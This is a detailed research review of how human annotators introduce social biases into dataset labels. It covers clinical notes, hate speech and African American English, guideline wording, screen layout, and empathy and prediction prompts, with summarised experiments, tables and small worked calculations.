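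The advice could also leave stereotypes in the labels, because stereotypes can be very easy for a model to learn. An annotator who always rated women's pain two points lower than men's would be following a simple rule. A model could reproduce those labels well, so this check would keep that annotator.

Agreement between experts does not measure stereotyping. Consultants who share a stereotype can agree perfectly, and a consultant who rates every patient as sicker than colleagues do lowers agreement while treating all patients alike. Disagreement may be a reason to define the categories more clearly or have the experts adjudicate, but a project can detect stereotyping only by comparing labels for different groups of patients.

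### The same case with a different patient

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would be to change only the patient's gender or race in a clinical note and see whether annotators' labels changed. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people make decisions about patients or rate their pain.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed participants eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man with a mental health emergency. They chose at random whether to describe him as Caucasian or African-American, and whether to describe him as Muslim or not mention religion. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. This choice is similar to labelling each summary for risk of violence.

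Some participants decided without advice. Others saw recommendations from a language model that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Each row of the table shows the odds of calling the police for the first group named relative to the second, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased advice |
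|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or Caucasian | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Others: African-American or Caucasian | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) |
| Others: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |

Without advice, neither the 102 clinicians nor the 108 other participants showed a significant bias against either group. The experiment did detect the gaps caused by the biased advice, so its size alone doesn't explain this result. Based on the intervals, clinicians' odds of calling the police were also unlikely to be more than about 20% higher for one group than for the other.

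However, the cues were very direct. In one summary, the man had not taken drugs or alcohol "as he is a practicing Muslim". Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a picture might reveal biases that an explicit statement doesn't. Some participants may also have realised what the study was about and taken care to treat everyone alike.

Research on pain has found effects of gender more often. *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain* (2024) reviews nine studies, eight of which concluded that a patient's gender influenced how students perceived the pain. In two of them, students rated women's pain lower than men's in otherwise identical cases. HealthDay also reports that nurses tended to underrate women's pain in a follow-up experiment to the study of emergency patients. But in *Medical Student Assessment of Pediatric Patient Pain* (2021), 248 medical students were told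 that a child was a boy and 251 that the child was a girl, and their average pain ratings didn't differ significantly (48.7 and 46.9).

These results probably apply best to annotators who judge how severe a patient's pain is. An annotator who only marks whether a note mentions pain has much less room for interpretation.

### Hiding who the patient or therapist is

Annotators can't react to a patient's race or a therapist's clinic if they don't know it. Hiding such details makes the most sense when the label doesn't depend on them. For example, a rater doesn't need to know a clinic's reputation to judge whether a therapist set an agenda. Flemotomos and colleagues think raters should probably not see information like the therapist's stage of training. But they point out that supervisors need to know about earlier sessions to judge a later one properly, so they see a trade-off between objectivity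 and realistic ratings.

A patient's identity is harder to hide, because removing names and addresses to protect privacy leaves many other clues. The notes that Markowitz analysed had been de-identified in this way, but one still contains the words "This unfortunate 44 yr old woman returns". An editor could remove "woman", but a mention of pregnancy or prostate cancer would still reveal the patient's sex. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, report that clinical notes differ detectably by patients' race, and that these differences lead models to make different recommendations.

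Human annotators may not notice the same patterns as software, and a project can test this by asking them to guess the patient's gender or race after labelling a note. Clinicians made a similar guess in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (2026), where they rated replies to therapy patients and guessed whether a therapist or an AI had written each one. If annotators guess correctly more often than chance, the patient's gender or race wasn't fully hidden.

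Annotators sometimes need to know details such as the patient's sex or race. Abdominal pain can have different causes in a pregnant woman and a man, so an annotator judging how urgent it is should know the patient's sex and whether they are pregnant. Barcelona and colleagues accept that hiding race might make labels more valid, but say that people looking for stigmatizing language often need to know the patient's race for context.

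Misgendering is the clearest example, because nobody can recognise it without knowing the patient's gender. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (2026) covers 754 notes, roughly half of them about gender-expansive patients, whose gender doesn't fit traditional categories. Annotators found stigmatizing language in 62% of these patients' notes and 26% of the others (kappa = 0.85). Stigmatizing descriptions, one type of such language, appeared in 55% of the gender-expansive patients' notes. Without misgendering, this falls to 28%, compared with 14% for other patients. Annotators who didn't know the patients' gender would have missed much of the stigmatizing language.

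A project could collect two labels for each note, one before and one after revealing the patient's identity, and ask annotators to explain any change. If they often lowered their pain ratings after learning that the patient was a woman, without giving a medical reason, that would be good evidence of label bias. The method can't correct bias in the note itself, because the clinician who wrote it already knew who the patient was.

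## Experiments on guidelines and instructions

When a project can't hide who a text is about, it can still tell annotators what to do with that information, and the standard advice includes guidelines of this kind. Several experiments have changed the guidelines, or the way a task appears on screen, while keeping the texts the same. Most measured how much annotators agreed or how often they chose each label. Few measured a gap between groups or compared the labels with an expert's.

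### Detailed rules and agreement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, which suits a study of how opinions vary. Prescriptive annotation requires them to apply one stated standard, and suits a social media company that wants software to enforce its rules. Many datasets fall between the two because annotators receive a loose definition and fill the gaps with their own opinions.

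The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All the groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and only their instructions differed.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

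Detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply, but a short definition didn't help. Annotators who were given the definition disagreed about as much as those who gave a personal opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts caused disagreement. A brief definition can therefore appear to set a common standard while annotators still apply their own.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often annotators used each label. With two labels, chance agreement is $P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of the rarer label. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

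$$2p(1-p) = 1 - P_e = \frac{1-P_o}{1-\kappa}$$

where $P_o$ is the raw agreement. The rarer label then makes up about 20% of the total for the personal question, 20% for the short definition and 17% for the detailed guidelines. If the same label was the rarer one each time, the detailed guidelines led annotators to pick out the same posts without greatly changing how many they picked.

Those posts could still be the wrong ones, for example if the guidelines counted every slur as hateful, even when members of a group use it in a friendly way among themselves. Röttger and colleagues didn't measure error rates for different social groups, so their experiment can't show whether better agreement came with a smaller or larger gap between groups. They warn that implicit biases may persist even under explicit guidelines, and that a standard can disregard minority views if the people concerned have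 no part in writing it.

### Changing the definition

Longer instructions don't always raise agreement. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) separated the length of a definition from its meaning. In their preregistered experiment, 354 people in the US each read six news articles from a set of 300. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that each article contained linguistic, gender, political and context bias.

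For each kind of bias, the researchers defined three different concepts. Linguistic bias, for example, could mean biased word choice, grammar used to manipulate who appears responsible for an action, or demeaning labels for people. Each definition had a short version and a long one, which added explanation and examples without changing the concept. Each participant saw only one definition of each kind of bias.

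| Kind of bias | Largest difference between concepts (points) | Difference between long and short versions (points) | Agreement under the same definition (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.34 | not significant | 0.11 |
| Context | 0.21 | not significant | 0.18 |
| Political | 0.19 | not significant | 0.56 |

The choice of concept shifted the average rating for all four kinds of bias. For gender bias, participants gave higher ratings when the definition was about how visible women and men were than when it was about stereotypical traits. Two datasets described as measuring "gender bias" may therefore measure different things. Participants rated all the definitions as about equally clear, so confusion doesn't explain the shifts.

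But the concept explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias, and about 1% or less for the other kinds. Two people who rated the same article under the same definition still differed by 1.36 points on average, which is more than any shift from changing the concept. Agreement was only slightly better with the long definitions (alpha = 0.40) than with the short ones (0.35).

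This seems to conflict with the large improvement that Röttger and colleagues found, but the two studies added different kinds of detail. The long definitions of media bias elaborated on one idea and deliberately left out borderline cases and counterexamples, so they gave little help to an annotator who was unsure about a particular article. Röttger and colleagues also asked for yes-or-no labels on short posts, which leave less room for disagreement than six-point ratings of whole articles. Wessel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ross and colleagues in which a definition of hate speech did not improve agreement, just as the short definition did not in the experiment with 200 posts.

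Participants' political orientation and attitudes to gender had very little effect on their ratings, at most 0.10 points each once the researchers accounted for the definitions. If that limit applies to each step on the 0-to-7 political scale, the most liberal and most conservative participants could still differ by up to 0.7 points. An average over all the articles can also hide opposite reactions. If conservatives saw more bias in left-leaning articles and liberals saw more in right-leaning ones, the two effects would cancel out.

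The result also does not show that definitions kept people's attitudes out of the labels, because the experiment had no comparison group without a definition.

*The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which annotators from four demographic backgrounds looked for arguments in the same documents, using four different guidelines. The size of the differences between the groups varied widely with the guidelines, so a project can widen or narrow these differences through what it asks annotators to look for. But narrowing the differences between annotators doesn't remove an error about the people in the text that all the annotators share.

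### African American English and offensive labels

The main evidence on gaps between groups of writers comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech software. Crowdworkers had labelled 24,783 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and 99,996 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

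Twitter accounts don't usually state the user's race, so the researchers looked at dialect instead. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English, a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. Squaring these correlations suggests dialect could account for about 18% and 12% of the variation in the labels.

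A correlation alone doesn't show that annotators made mistakes. The tweets in the first collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database. The tweets in African American English that it returned may contain more insults than ordinary tweets in the dialect, or merely more words that outsiders consider insulting.

Sap and colleagues also checked whether single words were responsible for the correlations by recalculating them without the tweets that contained a given word. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the label "hateful" in the second collection, whose correlation with the dialect fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained two forms of a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility.

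Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. One trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, the program's category for tweets typical of white users. Its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94% compared with 88%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no problem. These error rates are calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct. The models were simple by present standards, but the labels would be no better for training a newer one.

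### Telling annotators about the dialect

If some annotators called harmless tweets offensive because they didn't know the dialect, telling them about the dialect should change the labels. To test this, Sap and colleagues collected new ratings for 1,351 tweets, chosen to cover both dialects, both collections and the various labels. They used three versions of the task, each with different crowdworkers, and five workers rated each tweet in each version.

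One version gave no information about the author. Another gave the program's estimate of the tweet's dialect and asked workers to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third described the author directly, for example as a Twitter user who was "likely Black/African American". Workers then said whether the tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. The table gives their answers for the tweets in African American English. In the average, "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

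| Question and information given | No | Maybe | Yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: none | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Offensive to anyone: dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to anyone: race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you: none | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Offensive to you: dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Offensive to you: race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

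Information about dialect or race lowered the average for "offensive to anyone" by 0.11, or a fifth. For "offensive to you", only information about race made a significant difference. Workers were much more likely to think that a tweet might offend someone than to be offended themselves, so the question a project asks matters at least as much as the extra information.

The experiment comes close to measuring a group gap but stops short, because the published results don't say how the ratings of tweets in white-aligned English changed. Call the average ratings without extra information $A_0$ for African American English and $W_0$ for white-aligned English, and the ratings with it $A_1$ and $W_1$. The reduction in the gap is

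$$(A_0 - W_0) - (A_1 - W_1) = (A_0 - A_1) - (W_0 - W_1) = 0.11 - (W_0 - W_1)$$

The gap shrank by 0.11 if the ratings for white-aligned English stayed the same, but it didn't change if the new instructions made workers more lenient about every tweet and lowered those ratings by 0.11 too.

The workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of them were white, and a message about the author's race could have made them wary of criticising a Black person's tweet. Sap and colleagues acknowledge both points. A further test could include tweets in African American English that fluent speakers consider friendly and others they consider insulting. Workers who had learned something about the dialect should lower their ratings for the friendly tweets only, while workers worried about seeming prejudiced would probably lower them for both.

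Labels from fluent speakers would also help show whether the lower ratings were more accurate, since some of the tweets may really have been offensive. Without such labels, the experiment shows that the instructions changed the ratings, but not whether they made them more accurate. A smaller concern is that a few unusually strict people could have affected the averages, because each version had only 81 to 143 workers and each worker could rate many tweets.

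Besides information about the author, the workers received instructions saying that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and that some of these words are harmless in African American English. The version about race also showed labelled examples, including a harmless remark by a Black author about losing badly at basketball. The experiment is therefore a fair test of a specific guideline, but it can't show whether telling workers the author's dialect or race would have had the same effect without a rule for interpreting it.

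Information about an author can also bring a preconception into the labels. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten annotators 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos and attached party names to them at random. Annotators were more likely to label a statement as favourable to immigration if it appeared to come from the Greens. They were also *less* likely to label one as hostile if it appeared to come from the populist radical right, perhaps because they expected something harsher from that party. (Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that language models use party names too.)

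A project that tells annotators which group an author belongs to should therefore explain exactly how that information should affect the label. A speaker's dialect can determine what a word means. A party's name may help annotators interpret a vague statement, but it shouldn't change the label of a statement that already takes a clear position.

### Examples that annotators copy

Guidelines usually include examples, and annotators who write text tend to imitate them. Cui and colleagues' term "instruction bias" covers this effect. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied it in 14 collections of questions and other test items written by crowdworkers. For each collection, they found the most common word pattern in the examples the workers saw. On average, 73% of the examples followed the pattern, and so did about 61% of the items the workers wrote.

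In one task, workers wrote questions about how long events last. All three of the task's examples used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although they could have asked "For how much time" or "What is the duration". In another task, workers exaggerated the pattern in the examples: about 36% of the examples asked for someone's name in similar wording, compared with about 59% of the workers' questions.

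To test whether the examples were the cause, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for these two tasks with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the question about names, the figures were 32% and 8%. Only ten people took part, but the differences are large. Some of the repetition also comes from the task itself, since more than a third of the questions about duration used "how long" even without examples.

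These are patterns of wording, not social stereotypes, but the same mechanism could spread a stereotype if the examples contain one. Most of the pronoun examples that Cao and Daumé found in guidelines for coreference resolution used "he". People who write sentences after reading such guidelines might use "he" more often, but the experiment with graduate students didn't test this. It also didn't include annotators who only choose labels and have no wording to copy.

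Adding more examples isn't a reliable solution, because workers exaggerated the pattern even in some collections that had relatively many. Parmar and colleagues recommend more varied examples. A project could show each annotator a different random selection from a pool of examples and keep adding to the pool as new material comes in. For the hospital sentences, the pool should include nurses and engineers of different genders, and people whose gender the text doesn't give.

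### Screens, order and fatigue

The layout of a task can change the labels even when the definitions and examples stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 US crowdworkers to one of five screen designs. Everyone read a similar tutorial that defined hate speech and offensive language. In each design, three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets.

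| Screen design | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The design that produced the most hate labels yielded a quarter more than the design that produced the fewest. Workers chose both labels least often when they could tick them on a single screen. This design is probably the most common because it needs the fewest clicks, but it may also let people tick one box and move on without considering the other. Survey research has found that respondents often settle for a good-enough answer, and some give wrong answers to finish sooner.

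Kern and colleagues compared the majority label for each tweet across the designs. Agreement (alpha) was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. The screen design doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because different people labelled the tweets in each design and one person can easily change a majority of three. Comparing two groups that used the same design would show how much disagreement to expect from changing the annotators alone.

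Order also matters within a long task. When workers went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less often if it came in the second round. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators also became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more of the task. In the experiment on media bias, people spent 41% less time on the sixth article than on the first, but their ratings didn't drift up or down.

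None of these studies tested whether the layout affects some social groups more than others, but it could easily do so by accident. Suppose a project shows annotators 50 posts about women and then 50 about men. If they mark fewer posts as hateful towards the end, men will appear to receive less abuse in the dataset, even if annotators have no assumptions about either group. Shuffling the posts separately for each annotator prevents this and takes almost no effort. The effects of a single screen's design are harder to remove, because no design is known to give the right answer. A project can at least use the same design for every group of texts and publish it with the labels.

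### Rules for labelling gender

A set of guidelines for archive catalogues is the most useful model for deciding whether to label a nurse as a woman. In *Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2022) had five annotators label about 400,000 words of catalogue descriptions at the University of Edinburgh. Annotators had to choose a gender label for each person's name using explicit evidence from the same part of the catalogue entry, which could be a pronoun, a title such as "Mrs" or a family role such as "father". They were told not to use a person's occupation or name as evidence, and had an "unknown" label for cases without evidence. "Unknown" became the most common label for names.

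During the project, the researchers also replaced the labels "woman" and "man" with "feminine" and "masculine", because a text can show which pronoun it uses for someone but not how that person identifies.

Annotators still disagreed under these rules. The lead annotator and one colleague agreed well on the labels for names, with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.86, but a third annotator scored only 0.42 to 0.64 with either of them. Of the names that the final dataset marks as unknown, the third annotator had labelled about 15% as masculine and only about 2% as feminine. This annotator may have guessed from names or occupations despite the rule, or may have noticed clues that the other two missed. Havens and colleagues left the third annotator's name labels out of the final dataset because of common mistakes.

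Agreement was lower for labels that needed interpretation, with F1 scores of at most 0.57 for stereotypes and 0.48 for omissions, such as naming a man but not his wife. The guidelines also had a label called "empowering", for people who reclaim a derogatory word. One annotator, following their own rule, used it for women's honours and achievements but labelled men's honours as stereotypes, because the catalogue consistently focused on men's achievements.

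The archive project wasn't an experiment, because nobody labelled the same names without the rule. It shows that annotators can work with strict rules about evidence, but not how many guesses those rules prevented.

A label doesn't usually show whether the annotator followed the guidelines. Two annotators might both label a nurse feminine, one because of the word "she" and the other because of the word "nurse". *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes that annotators record which rule applies to a text, and that researchers then convert the rules into labels.

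The test of this method used four annotators, 200 sentences and 12 rules for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Two annotators labelled the sentences in the usual way, and said that they relied less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the work went on. The other two chose rules instead of labels. In two batches of 100 sentences, their choices led to the same label fairly often (alpha = 0.46 and 0.58), but they agreed much less on which rules applied (0.29 and 0.39). Some of that difference is unavoidable, because there are more rules than labels to disagree about. Recording the rules took about 150 minutes per batch, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling. Four people are too few to establish how much the method improves the labels, but it does record some of the annotators' reasoning, which ordinary labelling does not.

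### A weak and a strong guideline

The hospital team that has to label "The nurse told the doctor to wait outside" could write a guideline like this:

> Label the gender of each person and the tone of the sentence. Be objective, and don't let stereotypes influence you.

The warning is sensible, but annotators can't tell from it what to do. Someone who knows that most nurses are women may regard "feminine" as an informed answer, not a stereotype. The guideline also doesn't say whether annotators may leave the gender open. A stronger version settles these questions:

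In one example set of guidelines, annotators label each person in a sentence "feminine", "masculine", "non-binary" or "not stated", and copy the word that gave them the gender. They use only words in the sentence that give that person's gender, such as "she", "Mrs" or "father", and ignore jobs, first names and behaviour. They choose "not stated" if a pronoun could refer to more than one person, or if the pronoun is "they" and the sentence doesn't say that the person is non-binary. They label the tone "rude" if the sentence reports an insult, a threat or shouting, "polite" if it reports a courtesy such as thanks, and "neutral" otherwise, ignoring who is speaking to whom. In "The nurse told the doctor to wait outside", both people are labelled "not stated" and the tone is "neutral". In "The engineer thanked her assistant", the engineer is "feminine" because of "her", the assistant is "not stated"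 and the tone is "polite". In "The father shouted at the cleaner", the father is "masculine" because of "father", the cleaner is "not stated" and the tone is "rude".

The rule about evidence follows the archive project. Copying the word is quicker than recording the rule, and it makes mistakes easy to find, because an annotator who copies "nurse" has relied on the person's job. The archive guidelines count a singular "they" as non-binary, but many writers use it for someone whose gender they don't know, so "not stated" is safer here.

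The rule about tone defines rudeness by what a speaker does, which is a choice the team has to make openly. A team that cared more about how the listener felt would need a different definition, and the experiment on media bias suggests that this team's labels would differ too.

Before relying on the stronger guideline, the team could test it on a few hundred sentences. It would randomly assign annotators to one version or the other and give both groups the same list of labels. The texts would be matched so that they differ only in the job, such as nurse and engineer. In sentences that don't give a gender, every "feminine" or "masculine" label is an error under the rules. The team can then compare how often annotators make each error for each job to measure the group gap directly. It should also include sentences that do give a gender, because annotators who have learned to be cautious may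 choose "not stated" there too.

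## Training, reminders and perspective-taking

Even when a guideline is clear, the labels depend on the person applying it. An annotator can accept that a nurse's job isn't evidence of gender and still label the nurse "feminine" out of habit. Some remedies therefore try to change how annotators think, or select different annotators, instead of changing the guideline.

### Opinions that affect labels

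In 2018, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed a way to measure how far annotators' opinions influence their labels, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. They chose ten controversial topics, with two opinionated statements for and two against on each. Crowdworkers read definitions and examples, then labelled each statement "biased" or "neutral", or chose "I don't know". After labelling, the workers said how strongly they agreed with a main statement, such as "Abortion should be legal". Davani and colleagues used the opposite order.

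Having statements on both sides makes it possible to separate strictness from favouritism. One simple measure is

$$L = P(\text{biased} \mid \text{disagrees}) - P(\text{biased} \mid \text{agrees})$$

$L$ is the share of the statements a worker disagrees with that they label "biased", minus the same share for the statements they agree with. Someone who marks all four abortion statements as biased has an $L$ of 0, and so does someone who marks none, because neither favours a side even though their thresholds differ. Someone who supports legal abortion and marks only the two statements against it has an $L$ of 1.

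Hube and colleagues expected workers to call a statement neutral when they agreed with it, and their 2019 follow-up study confirmed this. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that workers with strong opinions produced biased labels, and the 2019 study found this even among experienced workers. Doing a lot of crowdwork therefore doesn't seem to teach people to set their opinions aside. In the 2019 study, Hube and colleagues also tried two remedies, reminding workers of their own bias and asking them to judge as other people would.

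### Predicting other people's answers

In *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) tested the effect of asking annotators to predict other people's labels. In their first experiment, 641 Democrats and 619 Republicans in the US read a definition of an argument and judged whether political statements met it, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). They then predicted a range for the average answer of about 1,000 other participants, half from each party. The table shows median answers for the four statements the researchers analysed, using the midpoint of each range as the prediction.

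| Position and type of answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic position: own judgement | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Democratic position: prediction | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Republican position: own judgement | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Republican position: prediction | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The gap between the parties almost disappeared. In a second experiment with 330 people, it fell from 0.05 for one kind of statement and 0.10 for the other to 0.01 for both. Paying for accurate predictions made no significant difference, so a project could use the method without bonuses.

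But the predictions weren't always better labels. The researchers had chosen statements that met their definition of an argument, so the right answer was on the "argument" side of the scale. For the Democratic statements, the average answer fell from about 0.67 for people's own judgements to 0.58 for their predictions. This also made the predictions a poor estimate of the average judgement, which participants were trying to guess. The second experiment, in which participants predicted each party's answers separately, suggests that asking for predictions introduced a new assumption about other annotators. Participants expected Republicans to reject the Democratic statements more than Republicans did.

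Predictions varied much less from person to person than judgements did, which is an advantage when a project has few annotators. Let $b$ be the error that the predictions share, and let $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_J$ be the standard deviations of predictions and judgements. With $n$ annotators drawn equally from both parties, predictions will be closer to the true average, in expected squared error, if

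$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} < \frac{\sigma_J^2}{n}, \quad \text{or} \quad n < \frac{\sigma_J^2 - \sigma_P^2}{b^2}$$

If $b$ is 0.1, $\sigma_J$ is 0.3 and $\sigma_P$ is 0.15, predictions are better with up to six annotators. If people guess more accurately, so that $b$ is 0.05, predictions are better with up to 26. Jakobsen and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the real answers and found that predictions did better with fewer than 19 annotators per statement. When all the annotators came from one party, predictions did better with up to about 40.

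The method makes most sense when groups disagree and a project wants the view of the whole population. It is much less suitable for correcting an error that most people share. An annotator who would have labelled the nurse "not stated" may correctly predict that most people would choose "feminine", and that prediction adds another wrong label. The project also has to know which groups disagree to tell annotators whose answers to predict. Jakobsen and colleagues knew this because they had picked statements on which the parties disagreed in a pilot study.

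### Empathy exercises

A different approach is to prepare annotators before they label. In *Labeling In Their Shoes*, Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025) had annotators identify sexist content and tested cognitive empathy priming, an exercise meant to help them consider perspectives beyond their own. Primed annotators matched the experts' consensus 8 to 20 percentage points more often than unprimed ones. Language models trained on the primed annotators' labels matched the experts about 16% better than models trained on ordinary labels. If that increase is relative, a model that had matched the experts on 60% of texts would match them on about 70%. *Putting Yourself in Someone Else's Shoes*, an earlier abstract from the same project, reports that priming also raised agreement between annotators.

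These would be large gains for little effort, but the 2025 publication is a one-page abstract that doesn't describe the exercise, the number of annotators, how long the effect lasted or what the comparison group did. If the comparison group started labelling without any exercise, the primed annotators may have improved because the exercise slowed them down or made clear that the researchers were concerned about sexism. Giving the comparison group an unrelated exercise of the same length would help test whether slowing down explains the improvement.

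The experts' labels are a fair standard only if the experts don't overlook some kinds of sexism themselves. Kwon and colleagues report that their results held up when they accounted for possible expert bias, though the abstract doesn't describe how they did this. The researchers also judged the models against expert labels, so the models' improvement isn't separate evidence that the labels became more accurate.

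Neither abstract reports a gap between groups, and a higher overall match with experts could hide one. Suppose annotators label 100 posts about white women and 100 about Black women, and match the experts on 70 in each set. After an empathy exercise, they match on 90 of the posts about white women and 76 of those about Black women. The overall match has risen by 13 percentage points, well within the range that Kwon and colleagues found, but there is now a 14-point gap between the groups.

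This could happen if annotators find it easier to imagine some people's perspectives than others'. PsyPost's *Romantic relationships can help men recognize sexism, new research finds* describes an experiment in which men read about a woman's experience. When the text described her as their romantic partner rather than a friend or a stranger, they were more likely to take her perspective and rated the situation as more sexist. Annotators mostly read about strangers, so a perspective-taking exercise may have to work in the cases where people empathize least.

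A higher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. A man who imagines his partner in a scene may notice sexism he would otherwise have missed, or he may only feel protective. In the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, annotators with stronger benevolent sexism gave more hate labels but agreed less with the experts. A test of an empathy exercise should therefore include harmless posts about women, to check whether annotators start calling those sexist too.

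### Training in the task

Most annotator training teaches people to apply the guidelines, through practice items, feedback and meetings where they compare answers, and doesn't mention prejudice. For *Investigating Stylistic Profiles for the Task of Empathy Classification* (2023), two experienced graduate students reviewed the annotators' work on medical essays and updated the guidelines after each batch. The two reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.82, which shows that they had a common standard, but not how much their reviews improved the annotators' labels.

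Projects can also mix in items with known answers to check that annotators have understood the task. Doughman and Khreich did this in their study of jobs and pronouns, after giving annotators about ten example sentences. If a project tells annotators which of these items they got wrong, it trains them to give whatever answers are in the key. If the key says that the nurse in "The nurse told the doctor to wait outside" is a woman, the project will correct annotators who wrote "not stated". Annotators will then agree more with each other and with the expert who wrote the key.

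Spinde, Krieger and Plank (2021), in *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection*, compared labels from two crowdsourcing platforms and found the quality so lacking that they called for trained experts. Their comparison is a reason to try training but doesn't test whether it works.

### Feedback and second thoughts

*The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022) directly measured a gap between groups in a large randomised experiment. Participants read a short profile of a criminal defendant and estimated the risk that the person would reoffend within two years. The profile gave the defendant's race, gender, age, current charge, its seriousness, and the number of earlier charges. This task differs from ordinary text annotation, but it also involves reading a description and choosing from fixed categories.

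The researchers randomly assigned 949 US crowdworkers to seven versions of the task. In most versions, participants gave a first estimate, received a prompt or feedback, and then gave a final estimate. The table shows how much more often participants predicted reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants, in percentage points. The "twins" were matched texts, pairs of profiles that differed only in race.

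| What the task added | Gap, ordinary cases | Gap, twins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Consider reasons for the opposite answer | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Judge the same person with the other race | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Think for at least 15 more seconds | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| See what earlier participants predicted | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| See a prediction from a statistical model | 3.8 | −5.3 |
| Learn afterwards whether the person reoffended | 3.6 | 1.1 |

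None of the differences between versions was statistically significant. Participants in the plain version treated the two groups almost the same, so there was little bias for the other versions to remove. The experiment gives no evidence that asking people to consider the same person with a different race makes them fairer, although that prompt is an obvious way to turn matched texts into a reminder. A second experiment with 910 people, in which Black defendants in the profiles had reoffended more often than white ones, also found no significant effect on the gap between the two groups.

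Feedback on the right answer didn't significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. This may be weak evidence about training annotators, because six facts about a defendant don't reliably predict what the defendant will do, whereas an annotator who learns that "she" counts as evidence and "nurse" doesn't can apply the rule perfectly to the next sentence.

The versions did change how strict people were. In the first experiment, participants who had to think for another 15 seconds predicted reoffending less often than those given the plain task. They were more lenient towards both groups, but a project team that looked only at the total number of harsh labels could have mistaken this for a reduction in racial bias.

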